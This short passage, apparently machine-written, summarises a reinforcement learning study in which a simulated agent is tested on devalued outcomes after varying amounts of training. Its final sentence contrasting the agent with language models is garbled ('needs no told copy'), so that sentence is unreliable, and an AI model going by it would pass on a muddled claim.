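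*A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* describes a simpler experiment with a simulated reinforcement learning agent. The experiment tested the agent after 1 to 40 training sessions, changing the outcome's value from 1 to −1 before each test. After 25 sessions, the agent still responded less for the devalued outcome. Another version of the experiment switched off all learning after training and compared tests with and without devaluation. Because the agent is not a language model, it needs no told copy, but its results can't show how a language model would behave.
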